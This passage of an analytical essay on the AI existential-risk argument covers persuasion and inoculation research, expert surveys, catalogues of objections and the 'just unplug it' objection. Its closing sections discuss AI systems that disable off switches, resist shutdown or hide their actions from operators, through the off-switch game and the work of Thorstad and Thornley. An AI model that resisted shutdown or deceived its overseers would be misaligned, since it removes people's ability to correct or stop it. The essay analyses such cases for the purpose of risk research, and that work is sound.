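A person can resist a message by refuting it or by thinking of reasons for their own opinion, which psychologists call bolstering. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer, 2023) tested whether the strength of the attack matters equally in both cases.

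Their first experiment used 241 students who favoured drug tests for people on welfare. All of them read the same message, which contained three arguments against the tests: that most recipients spend the money on necessities, that they are no more likely than other people to have a drug problem, and that laws requiring the tests discriminate by social class. Half the students read beforehand that these were the strongest arguments against testing, and half that they were the weakest. Everyone then typed up to four thoughts and received a fake computer-generated score of 9 out of 10. Half were told that the score measured how well their thoughts refuted the message, and the other half that it measured how well their thoughts supported their original opinion.

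The second experiment took place in a laboratory with 287 participants. Its message proposed that students work for their university or pay higher tuition. The table gives average certainty on a 9-point scale.

| What the computer told students | Experiment | "Weakest reasons" | "Strongest reasons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had refuted the message well | 1 | 6.12 | 7.00 |
| They had supported their own opinion well | 1 | 6.66 | 6.53 |
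| They had refuted the message well | 2 | 6.38 | 6.93 |
| They had supported their own opinion well | 2 | 6.62 | 6.58 |

Among students who believed they had refuted the message, the label made a clear difference. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The paper reports the same figure for the second experiment, but that experiment's means and standard deviations give about 0.34. By the same calculation, the gaps between the "strong" and "weak" groups in Tormala and Petty's two experiments on exams were about 0.95 and 0.42. The effect went in the same direction in all four experiments, but its size varied.

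Every student in the 2023 experiments read a message, so there is no baseline to show whether refuting a strong attack raised certainty, refuting a weak one lowered it, or both. Only the exam experiments, which had control groups, support the claim that certainty rises.

The label made no difference to students who believed they had bolstered their own opinion. This matters for stock objections because people often answer them by explaining the AI risk argument again. For example, someone says that AI has no body, and the proponent replies by explaining why capable systems would seek power. The reply may be accurate, but it draws attention to the case for AI risk and away from the poor quality of the objection. In the first experiment, students who thought they had bolstered averaged 6.66 after the "weakest reasons", compared with 6.12 for those who thought they had refuted. Blankenship and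 colleagues did not set out to test that difference, and it was smaller in the second experiment. Still, it suggests that people discount an easy win less when they respond to the objection by going over their own reasons.

The questionnaire in the second experiment measured certainty in two ways, asking how sure students were that they knew their own opinion (clarity) and how sure they were that it was the right one to have (correctness). In an exploratory analysis that separated the two, the label affected clarity but had no significant effect on correctness. Blankenship and colleagues call this result tentative. If it holds up, fending off a strong attack mostly helps people work out what they think, which is much less worrying than making them overconfident that they are right.

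The other result is less reassuring. The students all read the same four arguments, but those who thought they had refuted the strongest reasons rated their knowledge of the topic at 5.60, while those who thought they had refuted the weakest rated it at 4.64.

### When a win feels easy

In *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, a review of research on certainty, Rucker, Tormala and colleagues (2014) predict that people become more certain after easily rebutting an argument, which seems to contradict the experiments on weak messages. They imagine two customers who both turn a salesperson down. One nearly gives in, can't think of a good reply, and leaves less certain. The other immediately finds compelling replies and leaves thinking, "I must really be right!"

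The two accounts are consistent if certainty depends on how people explain why they succeeded easily. The customer credits their own position, whereas the students who expected weak arguments attributed their success to the arguments. Armstrong could choose between the same explanations when he found that answering critics of AI risk had become routine. The student results deserve more weight because they are data, while the customer is only an illustration. But Tormala and Petty told their students how strong the message was. Nobody tells a proponent of the case for AI risk how strong the objections are, so the proponent can choose the more flattering explanation.

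Struggling to answer an attack has the opposite effect. In research from 2003, Tormala and Petty had students read the exam proposal and write counterarguments. A computer then falsely told them that their counterarguments were stronger or weaker than other students'. The students' opinions of the exams didn't change, but those who were told their counterarguments were weak became significantly less certain, while those who were told they were strong stayed at about 7 on a 9-point scale. Students' opinions were also less closely correlated with their willingness to volunteer for the exam campaign in the first group (0.16) than in the second (0.42).

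A proponent who struggles to answer an objection may lose certainty in the same way, and often should. One who meets only stock objections never has this experience, so their certainty could stay too high even if each easy win adds nothing to it.

A long record of easy wins could also affect certainty in ways that a single message can't. Rucker and colleagues report that people become more certain when they think they have more of the relevant information, whether or not they do, and when they learn that most of their peers agree with them. Someone who reads fifty refuted objections on a forum may feel that they have heard everything the critics have to say. They have also seen fifty groups of commenters agree with the refutations. Either could make the reader more certain, even if the reader is right that all fifty objections are worthless. This is speculation, because participants in the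 certainty experiments each dealt with only one or two messages.

Rucker and colleagues write that more certain people typically process new information less, perhaps because they feel less need for it. An overconfident proponent would then read the next objection less carefully. Certainty does not always increase resistance, though. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) argues from three experiments that certainty amplifies whatever effect an opinion already has, and does not always make the opinion stronger.

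These experiments can't show that anyone was overconfident. There is no correct answer to whether a university should introduce an exam, so the researchers had nothing to compare the students' certainty with. A rise from 5.10 to 6.16 on a rating scale also doesn't convert into a probability, so we can't tell whether the students adjusted by the right amount, only that they adjusted in the direction Bayes' rule implies.

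### Inoculation against later attacks

The other line of research is on how people respond to a new attack after seeing earlier ones refuted. The psychologist William McGuire began it around 1960. He thought people protect many of their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them, and so become very confident but have no practice in defending them. He compared these people to someone who grows up in a germ-free environment. He expected weakened counterarguments to help them resist stronger ones, just as a vaccine containing a weakened virus helps the body resist a stronger one. In his experiments, a refutational defence was a short text that mentioned some counterarguments to a belief and then refuted them in detail.

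Proponents of the AI risk argument have written many texts of this kind. A page that replies to "just unplug it" and other stock objections is a refutational defence for readers who already accept the argument.

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested 168 students at the University of Illinois. He chose four health beliefs that nearly all students accepted, including "Everyone should brush his teeth after every meal if at all possible". The students, who thought they were taking a test of analytical ability, read passages of about 600 words and underlined the main points. Some passages supported a belief, some refuted counterarguments to it, and some attacked it. At the end, they rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

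One refutational passage defended the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year. It answered the objections that check-ups would overwhelm medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. A student might then read an attack that made these same two points at full strength, or one that argued instead that regular check-ups encourage hypochondria and that people with symptoms would put off seeing a doctor until their next check-up.

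Average agreement was 12.44 for beliefs the students had read nothing about, and 9.94 for beliefs McGuire had attacked without a defence. The table shows agreement when a defence came before the attack.

| What students read before the attack | Attack repeated the refuted points | Attack made new points |
|---|---|---|
| Refutations only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments only | (no points refuted) | 10.54 |
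| Supporting arguments, then refutations | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutations, then supporting arguments | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Refutations alone protected a belief almost completely against the points they had covered, but not against new points. Agreement after an attack using new points was 9.96, practically the same as the 9.94 of students with no defence. The result was similar when the refutations came after the attack. They restored agreement to 12.31 if they answered the points in the attack and left it at 9.62 if they answered other points.

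On this evidence, practising replies to "AI has no body" would not make a proponent better prepared for Thorstad's objection that power can be useful to a system without the system pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Reviewing those replies after reading Thorstad would not help either.

The refutations also did not strengthen belief on their own, and had an effect only when the belief was attacked. Students who read refutations but no attack averaged 11.30, compared with 12.44 for untouched beliefs, a difference that was not significant. McGuire points out that the beliefs started so near the top of the scale that they had little room to rise. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that reading a refuted objection makes people believe more strongly.

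### Repeated points and new ones

Other studies found that refutations do protect against new points. Demetrios Papageorgis and McGuire reported this effect in 1961, though it was weaker than the protection against points the refutations had covered. A second early study by McGuire also found the effect.

McGuire suspected that timing explained the conflict. In the two studies that found broader protection, two days or a week passed between the defence and the attack, while in the experiment with 168 students the attack came immediately. He reasoned that refutations show people that others can attack their belief, which motivates them to look for more support. This takes time, especially for people who have never had to defend the belief. If he was right, giving students supporting arguments along with the refutations should remove the need to wait, and it did. Agreement among students given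 both was above 11 after an attack with new points. He also expected the benefit to fade eventually, as people lost the motivation to look for support.

This explanation also fits the students in Tormala and Petty's study who resisted a "weak" message and then gave way to new arguments 15 minutes later. They had little time to prepare and no reason to think their opinion needed more support.

A 2010 meta-analysis of 54 cases from inoculation research, by John Banas and Stephen Rains, found that refutational messages protected beliefs equally well against objections they had already refuted and new ones. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) gives the effect size as f = 0.21 compared with no message and f = 0.11 compared with supporting arguments. For two groups, f is half the difference between their means in standard deviations, so the differences are about 0.4 and 0.2.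 A difference of 0.4 is useful but far from complete protection. It means that a typical person who has read the refutations ends up with a stronger belief than about two-thirds of those who have read nothing.

The meta-analysis could not include any of McGuire's own experiments because he had published too little statistical information, so it neither counts nor explains his result of 9.96. But it contains far more evidence than one experiment with 168 students, so its result is the better guide to what usually happens. *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?* (Ivanov, Pfau and Parker, 2009) cites a 2008 analysis of 39 studies by Banas and Rains that found no statistically significant difference in protection between repeated and new points, though a small difference could still exist.

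Proponents usually meet a new objection weeks or years after reading a refutation. If McGuire was right about timing, they are more like the participants in the delayed studies, and practice with stock objections probably gives them some resistance to objections they have never seen.

Proponents also face more than one attack. Ivanov and colleagues tested this with 433 participants and advertising-style messages about cars and televisions made in Japan or the United States. A second attack could weaken the defence, or it could strengthen it by making people practise again. Inoculation lost some of its effect after the second attack, but it still worked better than supporting arguments, a repair message sent after the first attack, or no message. It made no difference whether the second attack repeated the first or made different points. The experiment used only two attacks, though, and a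 proponent answers far more over several years.

Fransen and colleagues repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands and published their plan of analysis in advance. The experiment tested belief in the value of antibiotics and of investing in education, and students faced a strong attack on both beliefs two to seven days after the initial reading. On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read refutations, 2.22 among those who had read nothing, and 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments. The drop was a little over a third smaller with refutations than with no reading.

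The average combines different results for the two topics. For education, belief fell by 1.74 points with refutations and 3.04 without, a clear benefit. For antibiotics, it fell by 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that was not significant. Fransen and colleagues suggest that their antibiotics messages, which were more than 60 years old, may have seemed out of date. The original experiment used attacks that repeated the refuted points, so a successful replication doesn't establish how well refutations protect against attacks that raise new points.

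### Resistance and good judgement

McGuire warned that his results on truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth, might not apply to controversial beliefs. Everyone who believes that advanced AI could cause human extinction knows that others reject this belief. People who already know that their belief is open to attack don't need refutations to show them this, and would be more motivated to use supporting arguments. They might even avoid refutations, which would remind them how formidable the counterarguments are. Ivanov and colleagues found an effect for opinions about where televisions are made, which are not truisms, but those opinions matter less to people than a belief about human survival.

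Inoculation researchers count a defence as successful when a belief survives an attack, whether or not the belief is true or the attack is good. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had prepared all the messages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence. When Fransen and colleagues asked 56 students to rate the truisms from the first inoculation experiment, the average ratings ranged from 6.25 to 11.73 out of 15, too low for any to qualify as a truism today. A refutational defence could have protected those beliefs in 1961 just as well if they had been false.

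When a proponent with years of practice refuting objections is unmoved by a new one, the objection may be bad, or the practice may have made the proponent hard to persuade. This is another reason, besides the unequal scrutiny that Kelly describes, to be careful when proponents judge whether an objection has failed. It applies even to proponents who have not become more certain, because refuting stock objections could leave their confidence unchanged and still make them less likely to change their minds when they should.

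Refuting weak objections could make people stubborn, but it could equally make them better judges of objections, since they may have learned to recognise how objections go wrong. To test which happens, an experimenter could have people refute a series of weak objections to an argument and then show them two new ones, only one of which exposes a real flaw. If practice made people reject both, it would only have made them stubborn. If they rejected the bad objection and accepted the good one more often than people without practice, it would have improved their judgement.

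## Surveys and catalogues of what critics say

How much a failed objection supports an argument depends largely on how likely the critic was to find a real flaw, which is hard to measure. Researchers would have to plant a flaw in a long argument about AI, show the argument to critics and count how many found the flaw. It is easier to survey AI experts to find out how many know the ideas that the AI risk argument depends on.

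### What AI experts know about the argument

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people who work on or study AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field took part in.

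Premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence, but 63% of these experts, and 70% of the academics among them, had never heard of it or knew it only by name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that at least 37% knew a little or more.) A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want.

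Some respondents may have known the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Familiarity with terms is a poor measure of knowledge in machine learning too. 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook term for fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data, although many of them presumably do this in their work.

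Stock objections were also common among the experts surveyed. Of these experts, 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", 37% that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 42% that AI that can beat humans is too far away to worry about. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

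Experts who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more worried. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but this figure does not support that. Among experts who knew well what scalable oversight is (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had at most about 25 members, so 15% of it is three or four people.

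Field suggests that experts may doubt the risk more because they haven't read the research than because they disagree with it. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety. Each participant in the survey also read a short text, which was either an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about alignment, one of two other warnings, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that experts would worry if someone explained the argument to them.

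Experts who don't know about instrumental convergence are unlikely to come up with an objection like Thorstad's, but they might still be very good at spotting a mistake about what AI systems will be able to do (Premise 1). The AI safety researchers in the sample, by contrast, knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did.

Suppose that if Premise 3 or 4 had a flaw, experts who know instrumental convergence well would find it 30% of the time, and other experts 2% of the time. If 21% of experts are in the first group, a randomly chosen expert would find the flaw about 8% of the time. When that expert's objection fails, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 52%. If we knew that the expert was in the first group, it would rise to 59%.

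People who publish objections may know more than the average expert, and Field did not ask whether anyone in the survey had ever written against the AI risk argument. The sample may also overstate what experts know, because people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. The answers date from before February 2025, and Field warns that results in this area from a few years ago may no longer hold.

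### Catalogues of objections

Proponents have compiled several long lists of what critics say. Yampolskiy's 2021 catalogue lists 35 objections in six categories. He drew on earlier lists, including Russell's and one by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. He said he wanted to find ways to reduce scepticism about AI risk, at least among AI researchers. According to Field, he puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%.

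The catalogue aims to be comprehensive, so it lists poor objections, such as "AI Can't be Conscious", alongside promising ones, such as "An AI is not Pulled at Random from the Mind Design Space". The second objection is that developers shape a system through training, so we can't assume that its goals will be as alien as those of a random mind. If training shapes goals reliably enough, that would be a real problem for Premise 3. Counting entries would give the two objections equal weight.

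The same objections can also appear in more than one list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) had already answered 22 of Cegłowski's criticisms, 11 about the argument itself and 11 about how the argument and its supporters look from outside. Someone who adds up the refutations in both lists will count some of Cegłowski's objections twice, which is an extreme case of correlated critics.

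Yampolskiy also sorts the critics into six types: people with no training in AI, AI researchers who haven't studied safety, professional sceptics, people who haven't read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the argument, and people with a conflict of interest or a bias. He may be right about most critics, but his classification has no category for a well-read critic who has found a mistake in the argument.

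In 2023 Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher, published a second catalogue, which sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Sorting them this way assumes that every objection contains a mistake. At least two of the catalogue's replies are weaker than the objections they answer.

The first objection comes from Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who says that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of events, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it gets more sophisticated. But Carlsmith gives the argument the same structure Shermer describes, in which the catastrophe happens only if every premise is true. Even if AI does harm today, a later step could still fail. Shermer's point is correct, though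 it doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is low.

The second comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who thinks there is a 90% chance that things go well by default. He thinks AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this is not necessarily true and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst. But Shah said only that it was likely. The chance that he is wrong is a good reason to take precautions, but pointing it out hardly changes the probability of catastrophe.

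In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, answers 13 groups of objections from his conversations and public debates. Many of these were with his friend Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, who believes the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. So real people, some of them eminent, do make these objections. But at least five of the 13 groups concern what to do about the risk, including the objections that international treaties won't work and that slowing down would let China get ahead. Both could be true without affecting any of the five premises.

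Because the stakes are so great, Bengio also wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He finds that the objections fall far short. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to take precautions, but a list of objections that fail to meet it can include some that seriously weaken the argument. For example, an objection that halves the probability of one premise, and so cuts the risk from 33% to 16%, would fail because a 16% risk is still plenty to worry about.

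In his earlier post *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote both sides of the conversation, asking questions as someone who isn't worried and answering as someone who is. This makes a clear introduction, but an imaginary critic can't object when an answer misses the point. *AI x-risk skepticism*, a catalogue by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, concludes that the sceptics' arguments "generally exhibit flawed reasoning".

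Proponents compiled all of these catalogues, which makes sense because they have to keep answering the objections. Short replies to frequent objections are also useful to someone who has just thought of one. But the lists were not designed to sample the best criticism, and readers shouldn't treat them as if they were.

### Three popular arguments and a verdict on each

Swoboda and colleagues, a group of academic philosophers and other researchers, examined fewer objections more carefully in the peer-reviewed journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The group chose the three arguments against existential risk from AI that they believed were most popular in the media, and rewrote each as numbered premises with a conclusion. They wanted to test the reasoning,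 so they did not claim to represent any particular critic exactly.

The first is the distraction argument, for which they found little evidence. They think ChatGPT is the more likely cause of both the investment in AI and the worry about extinction. They also point out that the governor of California signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They accept that attention to future risks could cause some distraction.

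The *argument from human frailty* is that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice, and that we needn't spend much on studying AI takeover scenarios because we already have good reasons to reduce these failings. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing them would importantly reduce many serious risks, but reject the conclusion. Separate groups of researchers could each act responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call the lack of coordination a human failing too, but if every cause of a technological disaster counts as a human failing, the argument has no specific content. People would also have to study the takeover scenarios that defenders would neglect to find out which failings matter most.

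The third argument is that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous system. It could refuse to build the system, keep control of the resources the system needs, avoid automating the whole economy, or keep the system away from weapons. Swoboda and colleagues are not convinced by the checkpoints that come after the system is built, because a superintelligence might make money on financial markets, manipulate people or hack into military networks. They start from a definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. Such a system would be very hard to contain, but their reply does not address a critic who doubts that anyone will build one, or that intelligence gives a system so much power over the world.

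The verdict is that all three arguments raise important considerations but don't give compelling reasons to pay less attention to existential risk. Only the checkpoints argument challenges a premise of the AI risk argument, mainly Premise 5, so the other two are misdirected as rebuttals.

Swoboda and colleagues also note that the media give critics plenty of coverage, while "hardly any scholarly publications" develop the critics' position rigorously. They name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception, and other detailed papers, such as Thorstad's, now exist. A shortage of rigorous criticism would give the AI risk argument much support only if many able people had tried to write some and failed. Few may have tried, because people who consider a danger imaginary rarely spend a year writing about it.

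### How weak objections crowd out strong ones

Most people will repeat and answer the objection "AI has no body" rather than Thorstad's, because it is much shorter. It can be stated in four words and answered in a sentence or two, while Thorstad's takes a paper to set out and would take about as long to answer properly.

Suppose critics produce ten careful objections and ninety poor ones, and people repeat each poor one twenty times as often. A proponent who replies to whatever comes up will meet 180 poor objections for every careful one. Even without avoiding any critics, the proponent would spend several years winning almost entirely against poor objections.

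Scott Alexander writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he has had the same conversation more than a hundred times, sometimes with very smart people. They tell him that people once worried about something, such as overpopulation or coffee, and it turned out fine, so AI will be fine too. He always replies that people have also worried about things that did happen. He tried to build a better version of the objection but found none that fitted the examples people gave.

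People can also favour easy objections when they question their own beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the AI risk argument, grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. In *Avoiding Your Belief’s Real Weak Points* (October 2007), he describes a tradition that encourages questions as long as they have answers. A rabbi might point out in a sermon that the seven days of creation conflict with the age of the universe, because he has a clever explanation ready. He would be much less likely to ask why God killed the firstborn children of Egypt to free slaves whom God could have freed another way. Yudkowsky suspects that when believers doubt, they attack their beliefs where they know they can defend them. Rehearsing the standard defence then makes them feel stronger, and they stop at the first reply.

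The essay relies on personal observation. It can be reconciled with Tormala and Petty's experiments, in which students gained no certainty from resisting arguments they thought were weak, because the rabbi's question doesn't look weak. A conflict with modern cosmology sounds like a serious problem, so answering it feels like an achievement. If Yudkowsky is right, the objections most likely to make proponents overconfident are the ones that sound formidable and have a standard answer.

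One objection is that worrying about AI is like Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Bengio replies that the chance isn't tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave a 5% probability to extinction-level harm from AI. Yudkowsky recommends asking what a smart opponent would say next. An opponent might point out that proponents often dismiss AI researchers' objections on the grounds that few of them know the safety literature. If so, the researchers' 5% estimate deserves little weight too. Bengio can partly answer this, because he trusts such estimates only "to some extent" and also relies on arguments about how AI systems might acquire dangerous goals. A proponent who stopped at the survey result would not have discovered that a further answer was needed.

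A list can have the same problem when its authors add the objections themselves. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), hosted by the research group AI Impacts, briefly summarizes each argument and gives a few "selected counterarguments". One argument is that people who agree about what is good today might, with much more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. The list's counterarguments are that human values may be fairly similar and that the same worry applies to anything that empowers people.

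A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* found the counterarguments consistently bad, "like you haven't really been talking to good critics". The commenter objected to including criticisms that no one would stand by, and suggested some that seemed stronger. One was that AI models now understand human motivations quite well, because they learn from human writing and companies then train them to work as assistants. Proponents often reply that a system can understand what people want without wanting it. That reply addresses the learning from human writing but not the training as assistants, which affects what a system does as well as what it knows. The suggestion is therefore better than a stock objection, though it is not a refutation. The commenter admitted that the strength of these criticisms was hard to judge from inside a community devoted to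 promoting the arguments for AI risk.

### Whether proponents looked for better critics

Proponents can reply, with quite good evidence, that they looked for better objections and found very few. In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about AI risk. Field chose the survey's statements using 42 of those interviews, from which a language model extracted the main objections. The interviewees had heard the standard arguments and could respond however they liked. Their most common objections included that AI is just a tool and that we can turn it off. Proponents who answer these are answering objections that experts raise, and Bengio was answering LeCun, who is about as prominent an opponent as he could have found.

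The scientist Michael Nielsen spent several months reading and talking to people to work out his own view. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he reports being somewhat surprised that nothing he found arguing that the risks are ordinary matched the depth of the best writing on the other side. He suspected that "the sky is not falling" was not an obvious subject for a serious book. He recommended three shorter critiques instead, two of them by Katja Grace and David Krueger, who both work on AI risk.

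This last detail may mean that outsiders can't find anything better because the argument is sound. Or it may mean that hardly anyone studies the argument closely enough to criticise it well unless they already find it worrying. In that case, the people most likely to detect a flaw mostly work in the field and do not count as its critics. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a reply to Grace and Young's list, fits the second explanation. It was written by an AI researcher who rarely posts on LessWrong, but it still calls the risk "absolutely real" and disagrees mainly about how soon the risk matters.

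Gates's interviews also show what experts say when presented with the argument, rather than what they would find after a month of trying to break it. The interviews are good evidence that stock objections are typical, but a proponent who treats those objections as the best available is still answering a weak man.

### Easy wins for critics

Critics can also rack up easy refutations, because many arguments for AI risk are poor. When Alexander couldn't understand the coffee objection, he asked himself whether he had ever accepted anything similar. He remembered Russell's example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the possibility of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had liked this as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But experts have also been right to call things impossible,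 such as perpetual motion machines. A single mistaken expert is as weak as evidence about AI as a single false alarm.

Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections contains another argument that is easy to rebut. He writes that some may call the possibility of someone deliberately building a malevolent AI an "undeniable" argument against scepticism. A critic can reply that wanting to build a machine that could kill everyone does not mean that someone will be able to, or that nobody could stop them.

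One of Field's respondents made a similarly successful objection to the text they had read. They complained that its author extended a trend line into the future, and pointed out that the same method applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than the shortest meaningful length in physics. This is a fair criticism of careless forecasting, but it casts doubt on only one way of supporting Premise 1 and doesn't affect the other premises.

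Bayes' rule applies to these wins just as it does to those of proponents. If AI were dangerous, people would still make bad arguments for the danger, and critics would still refute them. A critic who has refuted a hundred predictions based on films about killer robots has learned almost nothing about Carlsmith's premises. Even refuting a whole list of serious arguments might not settle much. Another commenter on Grace and Young's ten arguments was worried about AI but told them "you're not done finding arguments", because none of the ten explained that worry very well.

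## The objection "just unplug it"

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined machines that think more intelligently than people. He said that even if we could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled. President Trump sounds more relaxed. According to the Axios article *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, he said people will "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom". About a third of the AI experts in Field's survey also thought we could always turn AI systems off.

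People who say "just unplug it" may mean any of three things:

1. *A switch exists.* AI systems run on computers, computers need electricity, and somebody can cut it off.
2. *Operators will act in time.* The people running a system would notice that it had become dangerous and shut it down before it did serious harm.
3. *Institutions can make shutdown reliable.* Engineers, companies and governments could develop ways of shutting systems down that would work in an emergency.

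All three claims contradict Premise 5, that people will fail to contain systems that seek power. The claim about operators also contradicts Premise 4 if operators catch the problem during testing, because the dangerous system then never reaches deployment. The claim about institutions also contradicts Premise 3 if engineers can train systems to accept shutdown, because staying switched on is one of the goals that instrumental convergence predicts.

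The first claim is usually true today. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in the newspaper article *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* (2026) that shutting down AI in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy". But this keeps people safe only if somebody cuts the power when it matters and cutting it is enough.

### Why a system might avoid shutdown

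Proponents usually reply that a capable system with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If a coffee-fetching robot works out that it will bring no coffee if someone switches it off, it has a reason to disable the switch, even without a fear of death or a programmed survival instinct.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, tests this reasoning in a simple mathematical model. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is.

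Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, switching the robot off is worth 0, and the robot is 60% sure that the action is good. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore does better if it doesn't disable its off switch.

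For an action with an uncertain value U, the robot's incentive to wait for a human who never makes mistakes is:

incentive to wait = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the probability-weighted average. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the example, it is 6 − 2 = 4.

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and if there is any chance that the human will wrongly stop it, it does better to disable the switch. The table extends the example to a human who makes the wrong decision with some fixed probability. (In the paper's own model, people make more mistakes when less is at stake.)

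| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who makes no mistakes | Waiting is better if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

With these payoffs, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it expects to be wrong more often than the human. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let its only passenger, a toddler, switch it off.

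The reply about coffee holds for a robot that takes its objective for granted, but not for one that is unsure what people want and treats their decisions as evidence. However, a robot that is too unsure is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with another way of learning what the human wants might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. Their model assumes that engineers have already built a robot that wants what is best for the human. Premise 3 is that this sort of thing is hard to do reliably, so the game gives engineers a goal but doesn't show that they will reach it.

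*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the proponents' reply also needs stronger assumptions than they usually state. Staying on would help a system achieve many possible goals, but a system may have several goals at once, and one may be to respect people's wishes. Proponents also need the system to resist shutdown specifically when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals a system might have.

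Thorstad applies this to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects from staying on will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system would learn from an urgent request to stop that people expect something terrible to happen, and if it cared about their wishes, it would have a further reason to obey. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to build agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but isn't a threat to his life.

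The comparison makes Thorstad's case look stronger than it is, because people have kept dogs for thousands of years and a badly trained one can't do much harm. But he is right that proponents need to give some reason to think a capable system would care too little about human wishes to stop when people warned it of a catastrophe. He makes a similar point about a mathematical result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training doesn't constrain what a system does in situations it has never encountered. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

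The reply about coffee defeats the claim that we are safe because a switch exists, since a capable system might have a reason to interfere with the switch and the ability to do it. It also weakens the claim about operators, because the system may hide what it is doing from them. It doesn't defeat the claim about institutions, because they could try to build systems that have no reason to resist shutdown.

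### Shutdown tests on language models

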